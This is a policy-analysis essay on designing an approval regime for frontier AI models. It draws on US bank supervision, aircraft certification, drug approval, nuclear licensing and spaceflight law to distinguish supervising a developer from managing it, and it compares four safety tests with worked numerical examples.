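The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) treats a bank's practice as unsafe or unsound only if it meets two conditions. The practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or be likely, if it continues, to cause such harm or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The agencies kept the prudence condition because, without it,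 a bank could be at fault merely for taking a risk, which is part of its business. They also agreed that prudence does not require a bank to follow what officials consider best practice.

The rule has two lower levels of criticism:

- A "matter requiring attention" is a finding that the bank must correct. An examiner can issue one for an imprudent practice if material harm "could reasonably be expected", a lower bar than "likely", or if the bank has broken a banking law.
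- A "supervisory observation" points out a weakness, and the bank can ignore it. An examiner cannot turn it into a binding finding just because the bank has declined to act on it several times.

The agencies say banks should use their own judgement about whether, when and how to improve, unless a binding finding or an enforcement action requires a change. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* describes the proposed version as prohibiting examiners from "imposing their managerial judgment" on a bank. This is about as close as US regulators have come to writing the distinction between supervising a firm and managing it into a rule.

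### What the bank rule might miss

Critics told the agencies that once harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it, and that the word "likely" would exclude improbable disasters. The second criticism would matter a great deal for AI, because a law that let officials act only against likely harm could leave them powerless in the cases that worry people most, such as a 2% chance of a $500 billion disaster. The wording about the insurance fund is a better model, because it requires only that a practice be likely to create a material *risk* of loss. The agencies give the example of a bank without adequate backup funding, which might be healthy today but could fail under stress.

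Another objection is that the definition wrongly focuses on risk to the bank. In a comment on the proposal, Sufranski argued that the reading in Gulf Federal is unlawful, and that a practice can be unsafe because it endangers the wider economy, even if the bank is not at risk. The agencies replied to similar comments that systemic risk was a separate matter. Even if that focus is right for banks, an AI law could not sensibly copy it, since the main reason to regulate deployment is to prevent harm to people outside the company.

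The agencies also believe that supervisors applying the standard for binding findings could have caught Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates in 2022. That seems plausible, but the supervisors failed mainly at enforcement, which the new rule may make harder in one respect. Failing to correct a binding finding is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, so officials who want to issue an order on that ground must still show that both conditions hold. The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year. It accepts that a narrower standard for findings could delay the discovery of risks but considers this unlikely.

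### Aircraft and spot checks

Aviation offers a closer parallel to a deployment licence, because a manufacturer needs government approval before it can produce and sell a new type of aircraft. In *United States v. Varig Airlines*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1984) considered who is responsible when an approved aircraft breaks safety rules. In 1973 a fire started in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 on its way to Paris, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline and victims' families argued that the bin for used towels could not contain a fire, as safety rules required, and that officials had been negligent when they certified the design in 1958. The Court heard the case together with one about a small air taxi that caught fire and crashed near Las Vegas in 1968. A trial court traced that fire to the badly installed fuel line of a cabin heater that officials had approved.

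In the Court's account of certification, the manufacturer carries out the tests and inspections, and submits drawings, calculations and results to show that the design meets minimum safety standards. Officials review the material, make any further checks they think necessary, and approve the design if they are satisfied. The manufacturer must then show that its quality control is good enough for mass production, and each aircraft needs its own certificate before it can fly. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers for this work, so it relied on delegation and spot checks.

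The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims. Federal law protects the government from lawsuits over its employees' discretionary decisions, and the Court held that this protection covered the inspectors who carried out the spot checks. According to a passage quoted in *Proctor v. United States*, a later case, FAA staff had to make policy judgements about how far to trust a particular manufacturer and how to use the agency's limited resources. The Ninth Circuit (1986) read the Supreme Court's decision as protecting both the choice of a spot-check system and its application to a particular aircraft.

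Varig is about compensation, so it does not limit the FAA's power to refuse a certificate. It is useful here because it gives the manufacturer the duty to comply and the agency the job of policing compliance. This keeps responsibility for the design with the company that knows it best. If officials had designed the towel bin themselves, it would have been harder to hold Boeing alone responsible for it. But spot checks miss problems, as the FAA's review of the 737 MAX showed decades later.

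### Four tests

The three fields together suggest four ways to tell whether an authority is supervising a developer or managing it. No court has set them out as a single doctrine.

| Test | Supervisory review | Managerial review |
|---|---|---|
| What do officials examine? | The developer's plan and the evidence for it | The full range of plans that the developer could have chosen |
| Which standard do they apply? | A standard fixed beforehand, which more than one plan could meet | Their own view of the best plan |
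| Who proposes the alternative? | The developer | The authority |
| What remedy follows? | A refusal, or a correction that goes no further than the failure | An order to carry out the authority's plan |

A fixed standard matters most because, without one, officials could keep refusing approval until the developer proposed the plan they wanted, even if they examined only the developer's plan and let the developer propose every change.

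In practice, it can be hard to say who proposes the alternative. In *First National Bank of Lamarque v. Smith*, the Comptroller had objected to self-dealing in a bank's sales of credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies. His letter suggested several other arrangements and warned that he might act if the board adopted none of them. This gave him more influence than merely pointing out a fault would have, but the board could still choose. The new bank rule limits the remedy officials can demand. If they find a breach of banking law too minor for a binding finding, they can require the bank to fix it, but nothing more unless another law requires it.

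The tests are easier to apply to the earlier example of a model that could help a novice produce a pathogen. Suppose the law requires safeguards that fail against expert attackers at most once in 1,000 attempts.

An order of **"Do not release"** is supervisory if the safeguards fail five times in 1,000 attempts, because the model fails the standard and the developer chooses what to change. If they fail five times in 10,000, the model meets the standard, and officials who still refuse because they would feel safer with a three-month delay are managing the developer. The most drastic order can therefore be the least managerial, provided that officials explain what was wrong. Without an explanation, the developer has to guess, and after a few attempts it may ask officials what they would accept.

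**"Release only with this safeguard."** Suppose the model fails the test and officials order the developer to verify the identity of everyone who asks about biology. They have good grounds to intervene, but they have also chosen the solution. The order is still supervisory if identity checks are the only known way to meet the standard. If improved filters would work equally well, the authority should accept them. When the FAA orders a repair to aircraft in service, it already lets an owner propose a different method that provides an acceptable level of safety. An AI authority could likewise name a default safeguard and let the developer show that another works as well. In an emergency, it might have to impose the default first and consider alternatives later.

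**"Release to these customers first."** This order is the hardest to justify as supervision, because officials are choosing the developer's customers. They may have a safety reason, for example if a vetted laboratory is much less likely than an anonymous user to attack the safeguards. But that reason supports only a rule about which kinds of customer are safe enough, and the developer could still decide which of them to serve first and at what price. If officials put hospitals ahead of drug companies because they think hospitals would do more good with the model, they have taken over a business decision. If the statute is only about catastrophic risk, their reason also lies outside the law's purpose, as the Board's did in Gulf Federal.

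### Is the difference only one of degree?

A sceptic could reply that every standard worth having has the problem raised earlier about the word "acceptable", because whoever interprets such words makes the real decision. The practical importance of the new bank rule, for example, will depend on how examiners apply terms such as "likely" and "material", which remain matters of judgement, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026). The agencies refused to attach numbers to either word because they thought this would give a false sense of precision.

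The problem would be worse in AI, where there are hardly any generally accepted standards of prudent deployment. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they have written their own safety frameworks. If an official treated their current practices as the standard, the industry would be regulating itself. Otherwise, the official would have to decide personally what a prudent developer does. The bank agencies kept a way out of this dilemma by reserving the right to find even a widespread practice imprudent. That is sensible, but it restores some of the discretion the definition was supposed to remove.

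The objection is right that the line moves with the standard. Suppose the developer could release its model in three ways:

| Plan | Safeguard failures per 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|
| Public release with filters | 5 |
| Public release with filters and identity checks | 2 |
| Vetted laboratories only | 1 |

If the limit is 10 failures, all three plans are lawful and the developer can choose among them. If the limit is one, only the release to vetted laboratories is lawful, so an official who applies the law faithfully in effect dictates the plan. A law that demanded the safest possible release would always have this result, even if officials tried to defer to the developer's judgment. Uncertain measurements also narrow the choice. If a plan's true failure rate could be anywhere between 2 and 15, an official applying a limit of 10 has to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

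The distinction still matters. With a limit of 10, an official who would prefer the vetted laboratories must still approve the public release, whereas with no limit the official could refuse it. It is therefore useful to check whether an authority ever approves a plan that its own staff would not have chosen. It also matters who sets the limit and when. If a legislature sets a very strict limit in advance, developers lose most of their choices, but the rule is public and applies to everyone. An official who can set the limit after reading a developer's application can rule out every plan except one.

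## How the wording of a statute binds the power to approve

A legislature can keep officials from setting their own standard after they have read an application, but it has to do so in the clause that gives them the power to approve. An AI law might contain this invented clause:

> The authority shall approve a model within 90 days if the developer shows, by substantial evidence, that the model meets the safety limit.

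If a statute says that officials "shall approve" a model that meets the limit, they must approve it. If it says "may approve", meeting the limit only makes the developer eligible, and officials can still refuse for any reason that a court accepts as relevant to the law's purpose.

The clause allows only one ground for refusal, so the list of grounds is closed. Adding "and approval is in the public interest" would open it, because officials could fit almost any objection into those words. US tobacco law has a similar phrase, "appropriate for the protection of the public health", which the FDA relied on to refuse the flavoured vaping products at issue in a 2025 Supreme Court case. A closed list can be almost as loose if one of its grounds is an undefined word like "unsafe".

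The developer has the burden of proof here, and "substantial evidence" sets how convincing the proof must be. That standard can decide a case by itself. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the developer's evidence leaves a one-in-four chance that the true figure is higher. The model passes if the developer only has to show that it probably meets the limit, but fails if the developer has to show this with 95% confidence.

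The effect of the 90-day deadline depends on what happens when officials miss it, and Congress has written two different rules for this in US drug law. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. In response, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts that the FDA had only 60 days to object, after which the company could start selling. In the early 1960s the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the US market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the clock. Congress changed the rule in 1962. The FDA now has 180 days, and a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses the deadline.

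### A closed list: US drug approval

Section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21* now lists seven grounds for refusing a new drug:

1. The company did not run adequate safety tests "by all methods reasonably applicable".
2. The tests show that the drug is unsafe, or do not show that it is safe.
3. The company's manufacturing controls are inadequate.
4. The FDA has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe.
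5. There is no "substantial evidence" that the drug works.
6. The application lacks required patent information.
7. The label is false or misleading.

If none of these grounds applies, the FDA must approve the drug. It cannot refuse because the price is too high or because doctors already have five similar drugs. The agency's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations add more detailed requirements, such as data on how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, but each must still serve one of the grounds that Congress chose.

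A drug company bears the burden of showing that its drug is safe and effective, as a federal court confirmed in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, so it does not get approval if its trials are inconclusive.

Congress defined the degree of proof more carefully for effectiveness than for safety. Effectiveness requires "substantial evidence", which means well-controlled studies from which qualified experts "could fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works. This definition gives no ground for refusal to an official who has doubts but accepts that a competent expert could reach the opposite view on those studies, so the official's role is close to supervisory review. The statute has no similar definition for safety, which leaves officials a broad judgement even though the list of grounds for refusal is closed. Nearly every drug has side effects, so officials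 have to decide how much harm is tolerable for a given benefit. Congress later told the FDA to weigh benefits and risks in a structured way, but added that this did not change the criteria for approval.

Before the FDA can refuse approval, it must propose the refusal and let the company submit evidence and arguments, as the D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, has explained. The Commissioner holds a hearing if there is a genuine dispute about the facts. A court can review only the order that follows this process.

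For clinical trials, the same statute has the opposite default. A company may begin a trial 30 days after it files the necessary information, unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. This makes sense because a trial exposes far fewer people than public sale would, and doctors watch the participants closely.

### Methadone and the meaning of "safe"

In the early 1970s the FDA tried to use its power over drug safety to control who could dispense methadone, a synthetic substitute for morphine. It had approved the drug in the 1950s for pain, coughs and the short-term treatment of heroin withdrawal, and researchers had since been studying it as a long-term treatment for addiction. There was also evidence of serious abuses in its distribution. In December 1972 the FDA withdrew all existing approvals and issued a regulation that allowed manufacturers to ship methadone only to approved treatment programmes,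 approved hospital pharmacies and, in areas without such a hospital, a few selected community pharmacies.

The American Pharmaceutical Association, which had more than 50,000 members, sued together with three pharmacists and a doctor. It had little medical disagreement with the FDA, and in 1972 had itself recommended that the agency stop approving methadone for pain and coughs. Its main complaint was that the FDA had no power to bar most licensed pharmacies from selling the drug.

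The FDA argued that it could refuse a drug that was not "safe", and that a drug is not safe if people are likely to divert it to misuse. In *American Pharmaceutical Association v. Weinberger* (1974), Judge John Pratt rejected this reading. The statute requires a drug to be safe "for use under the conditions prescribed, recommended, or suggested" on its label, which Pratt took to mean safe when people use it as intended. The statute's list of grounds for refusal also mentions controls on manufacturing, processing and packing but not distribution, and Pratt inferred that Congress had left distribution out on purpose.

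Pratt also argued that Congress had given the job of keeping dangerous drugs in legitimate hands to the Justice Department, not the FDA. A 1970 law gave the department that role, although an advisory commission had recommended giving it to the health department. Under the law, the Attorney General had to register any state-licensed pharmacist and could revoke a registration only on listed grounds and after a set procedure. The FDA's regulation would have shut pharmacists out of the methadone trade without following that procedure.

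A footnote in the opinion matters at least as much for AI. Pratt wrote that even if "safe" had covered misuse, the FDA could only have refused or withdrawn approval. Nothing in the statute allowed it to approve a drug on condition that the manufacturer sold it through specified channels.

In *American Pharmaceutical Association et al. v. David Mathews et al* (1976), the D.C. Circuit adopted Pratt's opinion on appeal. Judge Carl McGowan agreed only with the result, and "not without great difficulty". He thought controls on distribution differed too much from controls on manufacturing for the mention of one to exclude the other. The 1970 law had also expressly preserved the FDA's existing powers.

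The FDA argued that without some power over distribution, it would have to keep a valuable drug off the market or release it even though people would probably misuse it. It also argued that it had limited some drugs to prescription before Congress explicitly allowed this in 1951. McGowan answered that prescriptions help patients to use a drug as the medical evidence suggests, since few people could work this out from a label. The methadone rules, however, were aimed at people with no medical purpose. The FDA's reading would leave "almost no limit" to its authority, and it could have used the word "safe" to justify a national registration system for dangerous drugs. McGowan accepted that the FDA might need power over distribution, but thought it had to ask Congress for it.

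Congress eventually agreed. Under a 2007 law the FDA can require that only certified pharmacies, or particular kinds of clinic, dispense certain risky drugs.

An AI law that copied the old drug clause would have both of its problems. Many feared disasters involve misuse, and a model could be safe for its intended use while helping a terrorist make a pathogen. The statute would therefore have to mention misuse. It would also have to state whether officials can approve a model only for vetted laboratories. Otherwise a court might hold that they can only accept or reject the release the developer proposed.

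### Aircraft: a duty to approve, with conditions

Congress expressly gave the FAA the power to set conditions when it approves an aircraft's design. The U.S. Code's section on type certificates (2019) allows the certificate to include "terms required in the interest of safety". The word "required" limits this power by excluding terms that would merely be convenient.

The FAA "shall issue" a certificate when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly, and meets the agency's regulations and minimum standards. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code uses "may issue", but that section lists all the certificates the FAA has the power to issue, and the more specific duty would normally prevail.

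"Properly designed" leaves room for opinion. The minimum standards are more precise, but the FAA writes them, so it exercises much of its discretion before anyone applies. When it writes them, it has to publish its proposals and treat all manufacturers alike. If an aircraft has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it, which it also normally publishes for comment. Frontier models would often need special conditions, because each generation can do things that nobody wrote rules for.

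In 2013 Congress told the FAA to replace many of its detailed requirements for small aircraft with broad safety objectives. Consensus standards bodies would then help decide which designs and technologies meet those objectives. An AI law could divide the work the same way, with the legislature setting the required result and technical bodies working out how to test for it.

Congress also created a mild remedy for delay. Under a 2018 amendment, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on a timetable for the main steps, and any step they have not resolved in time goes automatically to managers on both sides, who must deal with it. The manufacturer does not get a certificate by default when a deadline passes.

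### "Adequate protection" and the cost of nuclear safety

The central standard for US nuclear plants comes from section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure that a plant provides "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase. Another section lets the NRC impose further standards that it considers "necessary or desirable" to protect health or reduce danger.

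The relationship between the two powers came before the courts in a dispute about backfitting, which means changing a plant that already has a licence. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident thought the NRC's old backfitting rule had not made the agency examine systematically whether older plants needed improvement. The head of an NRC task force complained that needless changes had cost consumers billions of dollars. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule, under which it would order a change only if it substantially increased safety and the improvement justified the cost.

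The rule had exceptions for changes a plant needed to provide adequate protection. But the NRC explained that the exceptions did not cover new interpretations of what adequate protection meant. It would therefore ignore cost when enforcing an existing level of safety, but consider it when deciding whether to raise that level.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), Judge Abner Mikva wrote for the court that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must ignore cost both when it decides what adequate protection requires and when it applies that standard to a plant. The NRC may order improvements beyond that level and can use cost-benefit analysis to choose them. The court did not go as far as the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which had argued that the NRC could never consider cost when deciding on backfitting,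 or changes to existing plants.

Mikva relied on the wording of section 182(a), which mentions only health and safety, and on its history. In 1961 the Supreme Court had indicated that officials deciding whether a plant could operate could not consider the money a company had already spent on it. In a 1973 case about the Maine Yankee plant, the NRC's predecessor had rejected the idea that a plant's benefits could make its risks acceptable, writing that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed".

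The court struck down the whole rule because it was so ambiguous. Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the NRC could weigh cost above the level of adequate protection, but he called the discussion of section 182(a) dictum (remarks that do not bind later courts) because the parties did not disagree about it. The question soon became less important because, according to the NRC's own guidelines, the agency amended the rule in 1988 to exclude cost from "ensuring, defining, or redefining" adequate protection. The D.C. Circuit upheld the amended rule against a second challenge in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

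Officials probably cannot ignore cost completely. Mikva accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, so the NRC has to choose a tolerable level, and it would probably hesitate to choose one that closed every reactor in the country. Even so, under the ruling an operator cannot avoid a necessary repair by claiming it lacks the money, and officials cannot license a substandard plant because the region needs electricity.

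### Nuclear licensing since 2024

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Updating NRC Mission Statement* (2025) quotes the instruction that licensing should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congress wants to turn the nuclear regulator into the US industry's cheerleader* (2024) that the Act weakens the original safety standard by referring to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" rather than "adequate protection".

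However, that phrase was already in the old mission statement, as World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* shows. The new statement omits it and describes the NRC as protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. This may influence how staff decide doubtful cases. But the Act also required the new statement to remain consistent with the policies of the Atomic Energy Act, including adequate protection, so an unsafe plant is no more entitled to a licence than before.

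President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which directs the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety when it licenses plants. Using those benefits to excuse inadequate protection would contradict Mikva's ruling. But the order also requires officials to follow applicable law, so they can probably comply with both by considering benefits only when deciding whether to require more than adequate protection.

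The order directed the NRC to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, and to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can charge applicants. Missing a deadline would therefore cost the agency money, but the applicant would not get a licence as a result. This pressures officials to finish on time and risks hurried reviews, as the FDA's target dates do.

The NRC has since changed many of its procedures. In October 2026 it adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse safety data from government demonstration reactors. The agency says the underlying requirements stay the same, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Another rule limits contested hearings to 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on their complexity. It also leaves the licensing standards unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets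 six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Yet a standard can weaken in practice if the agency cannot apply it properly. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

The NRC is also changing some of the standards themselves. For 50 years, operators have had to keep radiation doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). An operator that can cheaply cut a dose from half the limit to a quarter must do so. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and keep the limits. Operators would instead take set precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, described this as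 "removing the ambiguity". The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) notes that the limits still rest on an assumption the president's order had called flawed, that any dose carries a proportional risk.

A separate NRC proposal would allow reactors in more densely populated areas if a comparison of "societal risks and societal benefits" justified it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. The NRC would have less discretion over radiation doses but more over where to put a plant, because it has proposed a different kind of safety test for each.

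### Four safety tests

An AI statute could define an acceptable model in at least four ways. Let *B* be the model's benefit, *p* the probability of an incident and *H* the harm it would cause. A safeguard costs *C* and reduces the probability to *q*. The legal ceiling on the probability is *L*.

| Test | The model passes if |
|---|---|
| Benefit | *B* > *p* × *H* |
| Ceiling | *p* ≤ *L* |
| Mitigation | The developer has adopted every safeguard for which *C* < (*p* − *q*) × *H* |
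| Framework | The developer has followed its own safety framework |

A hypothetical model would bring $5 billion in benefits and would have a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion incident. A $50 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.1%, the most the law allows.

| Test | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Passes: $5 billion against $200 million | Passes: $4.95 billion against $20 million |
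| Ceiling | Fails: 1% is above 0.1% | Passes, just |
| Mitigation | Fails: $50 million would avert $180 million of expected harm | Passes, unless another safeguard is worth its cost |
| Framework | Passes if the developer followed its framework | Passes if the developer followed its framework |

The benefit test is surprisingly lenient here. The model would pass with any chance of disaster below 25%, and the developer could leave out a safeguard worth $130 million more than it costs. The test also gives officials the most freedom, because nobody can reliably estimate the benefits of a general-purpose model. An official who valued this model's benefits at $150 million would have to refuse it. A model also adds much less benefit if a similar one is already on sale, so officials could refuse it even though it is no more dangerous than the existing one. The FRONTIER Act's standard, under which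 licensed evaluators weigh benefit against risk, would encourage such estimates.

With a ceiling, officials do not need to know what the model is worth or what a safeguard costs. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the limit, which a legislature can do in advance. But a ceiling can give harsh results. At a 0.2% chance of an incident, the model would fail even though its expected harm would be only $40 million. A single ceiling on probability can also miss the worst risks. A 0.05% chance of a $500 billion disaster is below the limit, but its expected harm is $250 million, more than that of the model in the example. A sensible statute would set lower probability limits for larger disasters.

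The mitigation test resembles ALARA and the NRC's backfitting rule. Officials have to know which safeguards exist, what they cost and how well they work, so they can easily end up designing the product. Their task is limited if they must identify a safeguard that the developer should have used, but if the developer must prove that no other worthwhile safeguard exists, officials can always suggest another.

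Used alone, the test has a more serious defect, because a model with a 10% chance of disaster would pass if nobody had invented an affordable way to reduce the risk. Nuclear law avoids this by requiring adequate protection whatever the cost and letting regulators consider cost only for improvements beyond that. Combining the two tests would suit AI better than using either alone.

The framework test leaves officials the least discretion. They check whether the developer kept the promises in its framework, so a developer that promised little will pass easily. A statute could require an authority to approve the framework first, but it would then need one of the other three tests to decide whether the framework was good enough.

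### When nobody can measure the risk

Only the framework test can work without an estimate of the risk. Such estimates are usually possible for drugs because, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI*, regulators mostly know what could go wrong. Liver damage, for example, is common enough and easy enough to detect that researchers can estimate its probability from trials. For frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell see "Knightian uncertainty", in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities.

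*Certified Safe* proposes a process modelled on aircraft certification. The regulator would list specific requirements for a model, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. *Certified Safe* lists the need for reliable experiments among the main challenges. Without them, a developer could complete every item on the list and still leave the regulator unsure whether the model was safe.

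The uncertainty affects the four tests differently. Suppose respectable experts put the chance of the $20 billion incident anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, and agree that the $50 million safeguard would remove 90% of it. The expected harm is then between $10 million and $1 billion, so the model passes the benefit test whichever expert is right. The safeguard would prevent $9 million to $900 million of that expected harm, and is worth its cost only if the original risk is above about 0.28%. Without the safeguard, the model meets the 0.1% ceiling on the lowest estimate but fails on most of the others. The ceiling leaves officials little choice when they can measure the risk, but when they can't, the result depends on which expert they believe.

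The benefit test appears to give consistent results only because the example fixes the harm at $20 billion. If the incident could cost $500 billion, a 5% chance of it would mean an expected loss of $25 billion, and the model would fail the test.

The first ground for refusal in the drug statute is that the company did not run adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods. An AI developer could avoid refusal on that ground by running the best tests that exist, even if they are poor. The fourth ground lets officials refuse a drug because they have too little information to tell whether it is safe. Officials might have to approve models that nobody understood if an AI law contained only the first ground, but adding the fourth would let them refuse every frontier model until the science improved. A legislature should make that choice openly, since otherwise officials will make it each time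 they decide how much information is enough.

Drug law also offers a route between approval and refusal. Before approving a drug, the FDA can let researchers try it on a limited number of patients and tightly restrict who receives it. Pratt accepted this power while striking down the methadone rules. An AI authority could similarly allow a limited release while the developer gathered evidence. This would work best for finding problems that appear often. If vetted laboratories used the model for a year without incident, the authority would still learn little about what a terrorist could do with it, or about a failure that happens once in a million uses.

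Another solution is to replace the risk with something measurable, such as the rate at which expert attackers defeat the safeguards. Someone still has to judge how well that rate predicts a catastrophe. A legislature could make that judgment in advance. Under the licensing path for advanced reactors that the NRC approved in March 2026, applicants instead propose their own comprehensive measures of risk and targets for them, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*. This makes sense for unusual designs and would suit novel AI models too. But an official who can accept or reject the measure in each case keeps much of the discretion that the words "shall approve if" would otherwise remove.

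## Whether safety can be reviewed without regulating commercial choices

A condition meant only to make a model safer can also determine who may buy it and when the developer gets paid. Two US licensing systems have tried to separate safety regulation from business decisions. In nuclear power, Congress made a federal agency responsible for safety and left economic regulation to the states. In commercial spaceflight, Congress told one agency to protect the public and to leave most other risks to the companies and their passengers.

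### Nuclear plants and the motive for a ban

A reactor's used fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. In the 1970s US plants kept it in pools on site because the country had no way to dispose of it permanently. This was a safety problem, since the waste might leak, and an economic one, since a plant might have to shut down once its pool was full. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven method of permanent disposal.

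Two utilities challenged the ban, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The Court held that Congress had given the NRC authority over the radiation risks of building and running a plant, and had left the states to decide whether they need the electricity, what it should cost and whether the source is reliable. An NRC licence therefore meant that a plant was safe to build, not that building it was "economically wise".

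This division made California's motive decisive. Federal law would have overridden the ban if the state had adopted it because nuclear waste was too dangerous, but not if the state had adopted it for fear of unpredictable costs and shutdowns. The U.S. Supreme Court found evidence of an economic motive in a report in which a state assembly committee called the waste problem "largely economic". It also noted that the law required only that an approved disposal method exist, so California would not judge for itself whether the method was safe.

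The utilities replied that the ban would end as soon as a method existed, however expensive it was. They also argued that the law came from a ballot initiative whose text openly referred to harm to people and land. The Court answered that nobody could estimate the cost before the government chose a method, and that voters had rejected the initiative. It accepted the state's stated purpose and declined to look further for the true motive, because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons and California could in any case have stopped nuclear construction by refusing each plant on economic grounds.

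In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the inquiry into a state's motive, though the justices did not agree on why. Virginia had banned uranium mining soon after the discovery of the country's largest deposit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not regulate mining on private land, but it does regulate the mills that then extract the uranium and store the radioactive waste. A mining company argued that Virginia's real aim was to prevent the milling and waste storage. Although the state did not contest this at that stage of the case, six of the nine justices upheld the ban.

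Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three of the six, thought courts should generally look at what a state did and not at why. Otherwise legislators would learn to hide their reasons, and courts might strike down one state's law while upholding an identical law elsewhere. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the other three, thought this went further than the case required. In her view, Virginia's motive was irrelevant because Congress had left mining to the states, but courts could still ask about motive when a state regulated something the NRC controls, such as building a reactor. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented with two colleagues. He warned that a state could now interfere freely with nuclear safety as long as it was not "boneheaded enough" to put its real purpose in the statute.

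A dispute over the closed Indian Point plant shows what remains of the inquiry into a legislature's motive. In 2023 New York banned plants being dismantled from discharging radioactive water into the Hudson River. The law's stated reasons were all economic, mainly the effect on property values, though its sponsors admitted that property would lose value because people feared the radiation. In *Holtec International v. The State of New York* (2025), Judge Kenneth Karas of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York called the question of motive a "close call" and gave the state the benefit of the doubt on it. He contrasted New York with Vermont, whose legislative record in an earlier case included the remark "Okay, let's find another word for safety".

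Karas struck the law down anyway, because it had a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiation safety. Holtec, the company dismantling the plant, would have had to find another way to dispose of the water. It made no difference that the discharges would expose people to only about a thousandth of the permitted dose. Mehta's *2nd Circ. Doubts NY's Power To Regulate Nuclear Discharge* (2026) reports that the judges at the October 2026 appeal hearing also seemed sceptical of New York's law. Massachusetts officials, relying partly on Virginia Uranium, have refused to let Holtec release similar water from another closed plant into Cape Cod Bay, according to Connecticut Public's *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water* (2026).

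Neither approach would work well for AI. Officials who wanted to steer the market could cite a safety motive as easily as California cited an economic one. And if an effect on business were enough to invalidate a safety decision, few would be valid, since almost any condition on a release affects sales.

### Rocket launches and the people on board

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, officials consider public health and safety, the safety of property, national security and foreign policy. They have 180 days to decide, and must issue the license if the applicant complies with the law and the regulations. They can also stop a launch if no other agency has to license the payload and launching it would endanger one of these interests.

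Mission success is not one of the listed grounds. A rocket that misses its orbit and falls into empty ocean may ruin its builder, but it hurts nobody the FAA is supposed to protect. The FAA considers reliability only to the extent that an unreliable rocket might hit someone. "Foreign policy" is a vaguer ground and could cover objections that have little to do with danger.

Congress has also barred most rules for the safety of the people on board. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* explains that this "learning period" was meant to spare a young industry some regulatory burden. It began in 2004, and Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 1 January 2028. Until then, the FAA can restrict a design or practice to protect those on board only if that design or practice has already caused a serious injury or death on a commercial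 flight, or contributed to an event that posed a high risk of one.

Passengers have to rely on informed consent instead. The company must tell them in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and must state that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. The passengers must then consent in writing.

The separation is not perfect. According to *Human Space Flight*, the FAA requires life support, smoke detection and a successful test flight before any passenger boards. A pilot who passes out could crash into a town, so a rule that protects the public may also protect everyone in the cabin. But the FAA needs a reason for the rule that concerns people outside the vehicle, and making the flight more comfortable or profitable would not be enough.

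An AI law could draw the same distinction between people who accept a risk and people who are exposed to it without their consent. A customer who buys a model that writes bad code took that risk voluntarily, as did the owner of a rocket that misses its orbit. The victims of a pathogen engineered with a model's help did not. A law limited to catastrophic risk would protect them and leave product quality to the market.

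### Seven choices that affect both safety and sales

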